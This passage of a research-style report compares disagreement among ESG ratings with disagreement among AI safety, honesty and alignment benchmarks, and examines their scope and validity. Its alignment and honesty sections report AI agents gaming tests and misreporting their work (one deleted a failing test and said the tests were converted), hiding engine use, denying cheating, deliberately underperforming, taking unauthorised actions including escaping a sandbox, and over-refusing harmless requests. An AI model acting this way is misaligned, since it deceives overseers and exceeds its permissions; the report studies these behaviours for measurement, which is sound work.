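Agencies also group companies differently. Refinitiv puts British American Tobacco in food and beverages, while MSCI and S&P Global put it in tobacco. But in 2014 MSCI's tobacco group had 36 companies and S&P Global's had nine. *Peer Groups Matter*, by Alex Kim, Kyungmin Kim and Jongsub Lee, calls the resulting disagreement the comparative industry effect.

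They started from the observation that agencies disagree about whole industries. Random errors about individual firms should largely cancel in an industry average. Yet for 28 metal mining firms in 2014, MSCI's average was 1.14 standard deviations below its mean, while S&P Global's was 0.12 above its own. The averages were closer for 28 securities firms, whose business is much harder to observe from outside, at 0.16 below the mean for MSCI and 0.29 below for S&P Global.

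To find the source of the disagreement, the three researchers rebuilt Refinitiv's and S&P Global's 2020 to 2022 scores on single indicators from the agencies' raw figures, then removed the differences one by one. For direct carbon emissions, industry-level disagreement accounted for 3.09% of the variation in scores. Applying Refinitiv's scoring method to both agencies' figures reduced this to 1.00%, and also using Refinitiv's peer groups for both reduced it to 0.11%. The researchers attribute the remaining 0.11% to the raw figures. Peer groups contributed 0.89 of the 3.09 points, or about 30%.

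They repeated the exercise with figures that matched less well, and with staff turnover. The table shows how many percentage points of the variation in scores came from each source.

| Figures compared | Scoring method | Peer groups | Raw figures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct emissions at both agencies | 2.09 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 3.09 |
| Direct emissions and emissions relative to revenue | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.68 | 4.16 |
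| Direct emissions and emissions from purchased energy | 1.54 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 3.10 |
| Staff turnover at both agencies | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

Peer groups typically account for 30% of industry-level disagreement, but their share ranges from 16% to 58%. Industry-level disagreement is itself much smaller than disagreement about individual firms. In the first comparison, firm-level disagreement accounted for 35% of the variation in scores. That share fell to 6% when both agencies' figures went through the same scoring method, and to 1.5% when the peer groups matched too.

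That fall is probably more important than the 30%. Berg and colleagues describe measurement divergence as fundamental disagreement about the underlying data. For direct emissions, the two agencies had nearly the same data and disagreed because they converted it into scores differently. Refinitiv ranks the emissions figure alone, while S&P Global also gives companies credit for publishing the figure, documenting it and having an outsider verify it. Berg and colleagues' decomposition would still count most of these differences as measurement, since both agencies are scoring the same category. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the rebuilt S&P Global scores correlate at only 0.74 with the real ones. The step that matched the peer groups also limited the comparison to companies that both agencies cover, so its effect may include differences in coverage.

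*Peer Groups Matter* adds a test based on changes to the Global Industry Classification Standard, which MSCI and S&P maintain and use for their ratings. Revisions in 2014, 2016 and 2018 created, merged or abolished groups, and one gave silver mining its own group. In the affected industries, industry-level disagreement was higher by a third of a standard deviation for overall ratings and 1.27 standard deviations for environmental ratings. Disagreement about firms within those industries hardly differed.

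This fits the peer-group explanation but doesn't prove it. The regressions compare affected industries with unaffected ones and don't control for lasting differences between industries. Agencies may always have disagreed more about mining, power generation and property trusts because these industries are complex, and that complexity may also be why their classifications needed revising.

Peer adjustment can matter even within one agency. *Beyond Marginal Risk* (Hu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares two MSCI scores for the same large American companies, one before adjustment to industry peers and one after. It estimates how each score relates to the chance of a large loss, high volatility and high trading costs in the same month. When the market fell by 5%, the two estimates differed by about one percentage point per standard deviation of the score. MSCI also updates the two scores at different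 speeds, so the paper does not attribute the difference to peer adjustment alone.

### Why more disclosure need not help

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) found, in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, that agencies disagreed more about a company when it disclosed more, the opposite of what we would expect if they disagreed mainly because companies publish too little. The study covered ratings of 5,637 firms between 2004 and 2016 from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters, whose ratings later became Refinitiv's. Disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of a firm's ratings on a 0 to 100 scale, which averaged 12.3 points. Within the same firm over time, an increase of one standard deviation in disclosure went with 1.4 points more disagreement, a rise of about 11%.

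Firms choose how much to disclose, so something else might have increased both disclosure and disagreement. Christensen and colleagues therefore studied countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. Disagreement also rose for firms under these rules, relative to firms that were not. They advise caution about this test because a few countries supplied many of the observations and some of the mandates had little effect. The published 2022 version of *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* reports the same main finding.

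Their explanation is that agencies use similar rules of thumb when they have no information. If a company doesn't report on an issue that its competitors report on, agencies tend to assume the worst. If nobody in the industry reports on it, they tend to assign the industry average. These shared rules make the agencies' scores agree, but the agreement is no evidence that the scores are accurate.

When a company releases new information, each agency has to choose which figures to use and decide what counts as good. Suppose two agencies both give a company that publishes no safety data 50 out of 100 for workplace safety. The company then publishes its injury rate, which is better than 80% of its peers', and its death rate, which is better than only 30%. An agency that relies on injuries now gives it 80, and one that relies on deaths gives it 30. Both agencies accept the two figures, but their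 scores are 50 points apart because they disagree about what safety performance consists of, and a third statistic would not settle that disagreement.

Christensen and colleagues could not tell whether agencies mostly chose different figures or interpreted the same ones differently, because agencies do not reveal all the metrics they use. They found that environmental and social disclosure drove the effect, while governance disclosure mostly had no clear relationship with disagreement. They attribute this to long-established codes of good governance. But governance had the lowest average correlation of the three dimensions in Berg and colleagues' data, so shared codes have evidently not produced much agreement. Christensen and colleagues expect the link between disclosure and disagreement to weaken, or even reverse, as analysts settle on common standards.

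*Peer Groups Matter* seems to find the opposite, with more industry-level disagreement where firms disclose less. Industry-level disagreement accounts for 14.8% of the variation in ratings of private firms but only 4.7% for public firms, which have to disclose more. Firm-level disagreement accounts for 8.9% for private firms and 21.4% for public ones. The two studies are compatible if agencies with little information about a firm rely on their view of its industry. They would then disagree less about the firm and more about the industry. However, the sample has only 65 private firms, so some industries may contain just one or two, which would make it hard to separate industry-level from firm-level disagreement.

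### Checks for AI benchmarks

To split the disagreement among safety benchmarks in the same way, an analyst must first sort the benchmarks' prompts into shared categories. If one benchmark tests requests for phishing emails and another tests requests for malware, they differ in scope if phishing and malware are separate categories, but in measurement if both count as cybercrime. The analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with narrower and broader categories, and rely only on the shares that stay similar.

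An analyst should also examine the comparison group. AILuminate's grades depend on its reference system, so the analyst should compare percentages of violations before comparing grades. Adding a few very unsafe models to a study can also raise the correlation between two benchmarks considerably, even if the benchmarks still disagree about all the other models.

A judge's errors may also be correlated across harm categories. An automated judge that passes any answer containing a polite warning would favour the same models in every category. The four regressions can test for this pattern, with models in place of firms and judges in place of agencies, if several judges score the same answers in the same categories. A large model–judge component would mean that the judges' disagreements do not cancel out across categories, so adding categories to the benchmark would not remove them.

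## Scope: what counts as harmlessness, honesty and alignment

Most makers of harmlessness benchmarks publish the categories they test, so scope is the easiest source of disagreement to check. Their lists overlap a good deal. Honesty tests overlap less with each other, as do alignment tests, and two tests with the same label may cover none of the same behaviour.

### Harmlessness

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released HarmBench in 2024, with 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories. They consulted the usage policies of AI companies and tried to leave out requests that often have an innocent purpose. For *SORRY-Bench* (2024), Xie, Qi and colleagues started from ten earlier datasets and found that these had less than a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud. They therefore wrote equal numbers of requests for each of 44 narrow topics, grouped into four domains: hate speech, crimes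 and torts, potentially inappropriate topics, and potentially unqualified advice.

The table compares these two benchmarks with AILuminate on ten kinds of harm. Each cell gives the heading under which the benchmark covers that harm, and a dash means no heading names it.

| Harm | HarmBench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Chemical and biological weapons | Indiscriminate weapons | Crimes and torts | All three |
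| Hacking | Cybercrime | Non-violent crimes | Crimes and torts | All three |
| Breach of copyright | Copyright | Intellectual property | Crimes and torts | All three |
| Abuse of a social group | Harassment and bullying | Hate | Hate speech | All three |
| General misinformation | Misinformation | – | Inappropriate topics | Two |
| Suicide and self-harm | – | Suicide and self-harm | Crimes and torts | Two |
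| Sexual content | – | Sexual content | Inappropriate topics | Two |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | – | Specialised advice | Unqualified advice | Two |
| Promotion of social stereotypes | – | – | Hate speech | SORRY-Bench only |
| Advice on operating dangerous machinery | – | – | Unqualified advice | SORRY-Bench only |

The table somewhat understates the overlap because HarmBench also has two catch-all categories, "illegal activities" and "general harm". A few prompts in these categories may concern a harm that no heading names.

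The benchmarks agree on crimes with serious victims and differ mainly on sex, misinformation and advice. Suppose a model refuses every criminal request but writes pornography on demand and gives medical and legal advice without a disclaimer. It would do very well on HarmBench, but on AILuminate it would break the standard in two of the twelve equally large categories, so 16.7% of its answers would count as violations. Both results would be correct. A company that sells adult fiction might reasonably prefer the HarmBench result, and a hospital might prefer the AILuminate one.

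A shared category can also contain quite different requests. Yu and colleagues cite an analysis in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as operational planning and role-play in a story. Two benchmarks could both cover violence, one mostly with requests for plans and the other mostly with requests for stories. They would have the same scope but measure it differently, and comparing their lists of categories would not reveal the difference.

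All three benchmarks leave out over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on each. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Whether over-refusal belongs under harmlessness depends on the definition. If harmlessness means not contributing to harm, a needless refusal usually does not count against it. But refusing to tell a parent the safe dose of a medicine could cause harm, so a definition based on consequences would include some refusals.

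### Honesty

Tests of honesty differ more fundamentally. People call a model honest when its statements are true, when they match what the model believes, when its stated confidence is justified, or when it does not flatter users by agreeing with them. A model can have any one of these qualities without the others.

*TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), tests whether a model's statements are true. Its 817 questions cover subjects on which many people hold false beliefs, such as health, law and superstition. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because larger models were better at imitating human writing, including its popular errors. They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. They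 score informativeness separately, because a model could otherwise get full marks by never answering.

This measures knowledge as well as honesty. A model that repeats a myth it has absorbed from its training data fails in the same way as one that knows better. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, separates the two by comparing three things:

- **The statement:** what the model asserts when the prompt gives it a reason to lie. In one example the model works for the public relations team of the rapper Ja Rule and has to answer a question about whether the failed Fyre Festival defrauded its customers.
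- **The belief:** what the model answers when neutral prompts ask about the same fact without that pressure. The benchmark asks more than once, to check that the answer is stable.
- **The truth:** the correct answer, which the researchers supply.

A model's statement is a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. A false belief is an error, which lowers the model's accuracy but not its honesty. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many models with high scores on truthfulness tests lied readily under pressure.

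A model might wrongly believe that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A firm asks it to write an advertisement for a hand-stretching gadget and would clearly like to hear that cracking is harmless. The model would be honest but wrong if it warned of arthritis, and dishonest but right if it called the habit harmless to please the firm.

| What the test checks | Honest but wrong | Dishonest but right |
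|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? (TruthfulQA) | Fails | Passes |
| Does the statement match the belief? (MASK, honesty) | Passes | Fails |
| Is the belief true? (MASK, accuracy) | Fails | Fails |
| Does the model resist pressure to agree? | Passes | Fails |
| Is its confidence justified? | One answer cannot show this | One answer cannot show this |

The truth test and the honesty test give opposite results for both models, although each result is correct under that test's definition. More questions or a better judge would not make the results agree.

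MASK treats a model's answers to neutral questions as evidence of what it believes, so it can detect a lie only if the model answers differently under pressure. If training has taught a model to deny some fact in every setting, its answers will match, and MASK will count the denial as a sincere error.

Confidence needs a set of answers. A model is well calibrated if, of all the claims it makes with 70% confidence, about 70% are true. A common measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

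$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error. Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $\text{conf}_b$ and a share $\text{acc}_b$ correct. A model that gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right has an ECE of 0.20. A model that always gives 50% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of 0, even though it is less accurate.

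Many tests record only whether a model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines, and even then the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people that OpenAI gave its models, the newer o3 answered 59% correctly and made things up in 33% of cases, while o1 answered 47% correctly and made things up in 16%. A benchmark that rewards correct answers would rank o3 first, and one that penalises false claims would rank o1 first. If the models declined the remaining questions, o1 declined 37% and o3 declined 8%, so o1 was right on about 75% of the questions it attempted and o3 on about 64%. OpenAI attributes these results to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false.

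Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a separate problem. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested it partly by challenging models' answers, for instance by asking whether they were sure. Models often gave up correct answers. Calibration alone would not prevent this, since a model may estimate its confidence well when asked neutrally and still give way when a user objects. Models can also resist objections too much, so a good test must include cases in which the user is right and the model should change its mind.

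Newer work studies what agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) report about their own work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent converting a set of software tests to a new format noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that the tests were converted. This resembles a lie in MASK's sense because the reasoning shows what the agent knew, but nobody had pressured the agent to deceive. Neither TruthfulQA nor MASK includes tasks of this kind.

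### Alignment

Alignment is the broadest of the three labels. It usually means that a model does what its developers or users intend, but tests of it measure very different things. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) audited 16 alignment benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, Chatbot Arena (where people vote for the better of two answers) and a test of following exact instructions. More recent tests examine whether agents cheat on tasks or exceed their authority.

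**Cheating on tasks.** The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker runs agents through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. Results vary very widely across 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences mean little, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Uncertainty of that size can't explain the far larger gap between the top and bottom of the list.

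Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using. This counts as cheating, although many people would call it careless rather than dishonest.

Other tests define cheating differently. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines cheating, or reward hacking, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. To make detection reliable, its tasks contain planted loopholes, and it records whether agents use them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts skipping a verification step and guessing the answer from incidental information as cheating. In their test of machine learning work, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) count an agent as cheating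 only if it changes how the score is computed or reported, or uses held-out data in training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies an agent as cheating if it leaves the scope set for the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit.

Suppose an agent is asked to analyse some data, notices that a folder's name reveals the answer, and submits that answer without doing the analysis. Thaman would count this as an exploit. Atinafu and Cohen would not, unless the folder contained held-out data that the agent used in training. AISI's classification would depend on whether the rules put the folder off limits. The US standards agency NIST would class the shortcut as solution contamination if the folder name revealed more than an agent could know in the setting that the test imitates. An agent that often takes this shortcut could therefore have a high cheating rate on one test and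 a rate of zero on another.

Sometimes the rules are unclear even within one test. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that asked OpenAI's Astra to show its ability at chess against a strong program. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. After Hoang added a definition limiting "your own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts, and lost. Five attempts is a small sample, but a drop from 20 out of 20 to none is very unlikely to be due to chance.

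The result shows that the first version mixed two questions, whether Astra breaks a rule it understands and how it interprets a vague one. It doesn't prove that Astra's behavior in the first version was innocent, because the clearer definition of ability also works as an instruction not to use the engine. Astra's failure to mention the engine is a separate matter of honesty, and the clearer definition doesn't excuse it.

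AISI's tests suggest that unclear rules do not fully explain cheating. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that most of the five models would not admit to cheating when asked. A test that records only whether a model cheated would not distinguish models that admit it from those that deny it.

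**Covert underperformance.** An agent might also do poor work on purpose and hide it. For example, an agent asked to improve a program might submit weaker code than it could write and tell the developer that the code is its best effort.

A test for cheating would probably miss this, because such tests look for agents that get a good score by illegitimate means. An agent that quietly does poor work gets a bad score and need not touch the scorer. One bad result also looks the same whether the agent could not do better or chose not to, which is why OpenAI needed matched tasks. Conversely, an agent that fakes success equally often on safety and capabilities work would show no gap between them. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list, is a later version than the model in OpenAI's study, so there is no evidence here that one model both rarely cheats and quietly does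 poor work. However, a low cheating rate would not rule out quietly doing poor work.

**Exceeding authority.** An agent can do excellent work, describe it truthfully and still do something it had no permission to do. Some of the coding agents in Zhang's study merged their changes into a project's main version without authorisation. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a UK evaluation took unauthorised actions online. A test that checks only the finished product would pass an agent whose unauthorised steps produced the right result. Gray Swan avoids this by counting boundary violations as cheating, but its single percentage then combines agents that fool the scorer with agents that exceed their authority. One incident can involve both. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July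 2026 escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

User reports suggest how much a test for cheating alone would miss. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions, 6.6% as unauthorised access and only 6.0% as reward hacking. These percentages don't measure how often agents misbehave, because nobody verified the reports and people notice a deleted folder more easily than a faked result. Even so, a low cheating rate is unlikely to reassure users about the problems they complain of most.

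Model rankings can also change within a single tracker. Gray Swan has 17 benchmarks, including one for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that benchmark, although they cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Resisting an attacker's instructions may be a different skill from resisting the temptation to cheat.

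Some evidence suggests that different kinds of misbehaviour have a common origin. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models that learn to cheat in training may go on to deceive people or sabotage research. If so, a cheating test might also help predict behaviour it does not measure. But researchers would have to show this by comparing scores across tests, rather than assume it because the tests share the label "alignment".

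### Legitimate choices and undocumented gaps

Every benchmark leaves something out, often for good reason. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of mental health conversations covering only US teenagers. They explain that risks vary by age and region, and that North American adolescents have the highest regional burden of depressive disorders. Someone running a service for adults in Japan can see at once that the results may not apply. Berg and colleagues accepted differences in scope between company ratings by the same reasoning.

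Users can make such a choice only if they know what a benchmark covers. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 38% explicitly ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, external regulation or societal standard. Only 34% explicitly document their blind spots. They coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indicative.

Benchmarks outside the 38% may still have good definitions, since a careful team may write its own and an established framework can be a poor fit. A company's usage policy, for instance, partly reflects its legal and commercial interests. Borrowing a framework mainly makes the choice of definition easier to inspect, because readers can look up who wrote the framework and compare it with others. To make inspection easier, Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers also state whose values decided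 what counts as harm.

They also found that 68% of the benchmarks use isolated, single-turn interactions, in which the model gives only one answer. For many harms, the number of turns affects how the harm is measured. Two benchmarks may both cover requests for malware, one with a single question and the other with a long conversation. For other harms, it affects scope, because the behaviour cannot occur in a single exchange. A model cannot abandon a correct answer under repeated objections if the user never replies, and an agent cannot exceed its authority if it has no tools.

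An agent's behaviour also depends on the agents around it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A cheating rate for agents working alone could therefore be accurate but a poor predictor of how often they cheat in a team.

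Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that claims about alignment should specify the level at which it was tested: the model, single responses, longer interactions, or the whole system in use. They imagine two medical services built on the same model. One passes on the model's first answer about a drug interaction, and the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines first. Testing the model alone could not reveal this difference. In an experiment with three models, adding the same instructions to help users check answers raised one model's score to the maximum and left another's unchanged. A developer therefore cannot test the instructions on one model and assume they will work on another.

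A benchmark that scores single responses is useful for comparing them, but it is misleading for its makers, or a company quoting its score, to call the result "alignment" without saying that longer interactions weren't tested. None of the 16 benchmarks in the audit scored whether an answer helps the user verify it, for example by citing sources or pointing out uncertainty. Any one benchmark may be justified in leaving this out, but someone who wants it measured cannot use any of the others on the list instead.

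Some gaps exist because nobody has yet thought of the behaviour, not because of a choice or a lapse in documentation. Yu and colleagues classed 81% of the benchmarks as testing only risks that their makers had defined in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures before partly restoring it. If one model passed OpenAI's safety tests before that change and another passed them afterwards, they passed different sets of tests.

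## Whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same quality

A benchmark's documentation shows which harms it covers, but not whether its scores depend on the quality in its label. Two benchmarks that cover the same harms might rank models differently, and two with unrelated labels might rank them the same way. To check this, researchers need to compare the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Psychologists developed the logic for this kind of comparison in the 1950s, for tests of personality and intelligence.

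### Constructs and methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) calls every test a "trait-method unit". A person's score on an honesty questionnaire, for example, depends partly on how honest they are and partly on how they respond to questionnaires in general. A single test can't separate the two. The paper therefore recommends measuring at least two constructs by at least two methods each, and comparing the correlations between all the scores.

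One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, which measured several traits both by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test.

| Scores compared | Construct | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty by ratings, honesty by word association | Same | Different | 0.12 |
| Honesty by ratings, courtesy by ratings | Different | Same | 0.74 |
| Honesty by ratings, courtesy by word association | Different | Different | 0.14 |

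The two honesty scores have the lowest correlation of the three, but they would have the highest if the scores mainly reflected honesty. The 0.74 correlation probably arose because children who liked a classmate rated them as both honest and courteous, the same kind of halo effect that may affect ESG analysts.

Campbell and Fiske wanted measures to show both convergence and discrimination. Convergence means that two measures of the same construct correlate well above zero. Discrimination means that they correlate more strongly than measures of different constructs do, ideally even when those share a method. Researchers can never finish testing for discrimination, because they can show that an honesty test differs from a courtesy test but not that it differs from tests of every other construct.

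When two measures intended for the same construct fail to converge, one or both may not measure it. The construct may also have several parts, with each measure capturing a different one.

In a safety benchmark, the construct might be refusal of harmful requests. The method includes the prompt style, the answer format and the judge.

### Rankings of 53 models

Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to AI. They ran 53 models, from very small open ones to o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Nobody had designed these benchmarks to measure every construct with every method, and many of their makers describe the construct only loosely, so the team compared the stated purposes and gave similar ones a shared label. They labelled HarmBench and SORRY-Bench "refusal", for example, and tests of whether a model recognises unsafe text "safety detection".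 Benchmarks with the same label may therefore disagree because they differ in scope as well as in how they measure.

They dropped eight of the 56 benchmarks because the rankings looked unreliable. On four, the median model scored almost as well as the best one, which left little room to rank models. The other four seemed to measure how well models followed an answer format more than their ability. In one, a reasoning test called bAbI, the instructions were to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north" for a route. 47 of the models scored zero on those questions.

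For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of models. They then averaged the correlations separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels.

Benchmarks with the same capability label ranked models fairly consistently. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety labels than for capability labels. Within the refusal, safety detection and bias labels, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero, so a model's rank on one bias benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so it is not due to old, weak models.

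The stronger agreement among capability benchmarks does not make them better measures of their separate constructs. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other, as we would expect if capability benchmarks all mainly measured some general ability. Summarisation was the only exception to this pattern.

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks measure different qualities. Their scores had an average correlation of −0.42, where a high over-refusal score means few needless refusals. So models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

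### One shared trait or two

A ranking depends only on total scores, and two models can reach the same total by passing different prompts. Desai and colleagues therefore also analysed the results on single prompts with item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing. It assumes that each model has some amount of an unobserved quantity, a latent trait, and that each prompt has a difficulty. In the simplest version, the probability that model $m$ passes prompt $i$ is

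$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's trait and $b_i$ is the prompt's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of passing. If the trait is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%. Researchers estimate all the traits and difficulties together from the table of passes and failures.

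Desai and colleagues took each pair of benchmarks from a set of 37 with yes-or-no scoring, hid a fifth of the results, and predicted them in two ways. The first way gave each model one trait for both benchmarks, and the second gave it a separate trait for each. They judged the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen pass was given a higher probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The table shows how much the separate traits raised the AUC. A figure near zero means one trait predicts about as well as two.

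| Benchmarks in the pair | Gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |

Separate traits improve prediction more within safety labels than within capability labels, which agrees with the rankings. A single trait also predicts results as well for an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark as for two capability benchmarks. But all these gains are small. With a gain of 0.032, the prediction puts about three more of every hundred pass–failure pairs in the right order. The confidence interval for that figure, 0.0319 to 0.0326, understates the uncertainty because it comes from resampling prompts and doesn't account for having only 53 models.

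The figure of 0.062 probably overstates how distinct refusal and over-refusal are. In the one-trait prediction, having more of the trait always raises the chance of passing, so the prediction fails whenever models that do well on one benchmark do badly on the other. A single tendency to refuse would produce this pattern, because it helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other. Desai and colleagues avoided this problem for privacy and unsafe behaviour by reversing the scores, but apparently did not reverse them for over-refusal.

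In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate trait for each of eight benchmarks, using 134 models, and then looked for common factors behind the traits. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and each correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal. All three belonged to one factor, which the researchers named refusal strictness. Refusal and over-refusal may therefore be largely one disposition, which the two kinds of benchmark score in opposite directions.

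The 0.89 also shows that some refusal benchmarks agree closely. Desai and colleagues' refusal group was more mixed, since it included a multiple-choice test and prompts in German, French and Spanish. As they acknowledge, the weak average agreement may come from the concepts rather than the measurement. Their method does not identify the cause, so all of Campbell and Fiske's explanations remain possible. Whichever is right, someone choosing a model cannot predict from the label "refusal" or "bias" alone how a benchmark will rank models.

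### Answer format and scoring

Some benchmark scores reflect the method of measurement more than the construct. Desai and colleagues made a comparison like the one with the schoolchildren, using several bias benchmarks that score race and gender separately. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark correlated much more strongly than two gender scores, or two race scores, from different benchmarks. The average difference in correlation was 0.72.

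They also ran a regression on pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to see whether a shared label or a shared answer format better predicts how strongly two benchmarks correlate. The formats were multiple choice, free text that a program compares with a fixed answer, and free text that a language model judges. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for the label. When they distinguished only between benchmarks judged by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the label no longer helped predict the correlation.

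The regression is weaker evidence than these numbers suggest, because it can hardly separate the effect of sharing the label "refusal" from the effect of sharing a language-model judge. Among the benchmarks it covers, only refusal benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and every refusal benchmark does so except a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench. That version ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, but it is a single case. The comparison of race and gender scores is more convincing because it varies the group within each benchmark and the design between benchmarks.

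Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results have a similar problem. One factor explained 47% of the variation in their eight traits, two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the content of the benchmarks, but the factors also match how the benchmarks were scored.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
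| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal of harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. AdvBench shares a factor with Health-ORSC, which tests how models handle health questions, and these are the only two benchmarks whose scoring relies on set phrases. The scoring method may explain this grouping, but so may the content. Content can explain the strong negative correlation between SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and a shared type of judge would not by itself make their rankings opposite. But where content and scoring change together, the correlations can't show which one matters.

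### General capability as a common factor

Two benchmarks can also agree because more capable models do better on both. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined track general capability. The researchers combined scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score, weighted so that models differed on it as much as possible. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among their chat models. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, with every scale set so that higher meant safer.

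| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answers questions about people when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
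| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
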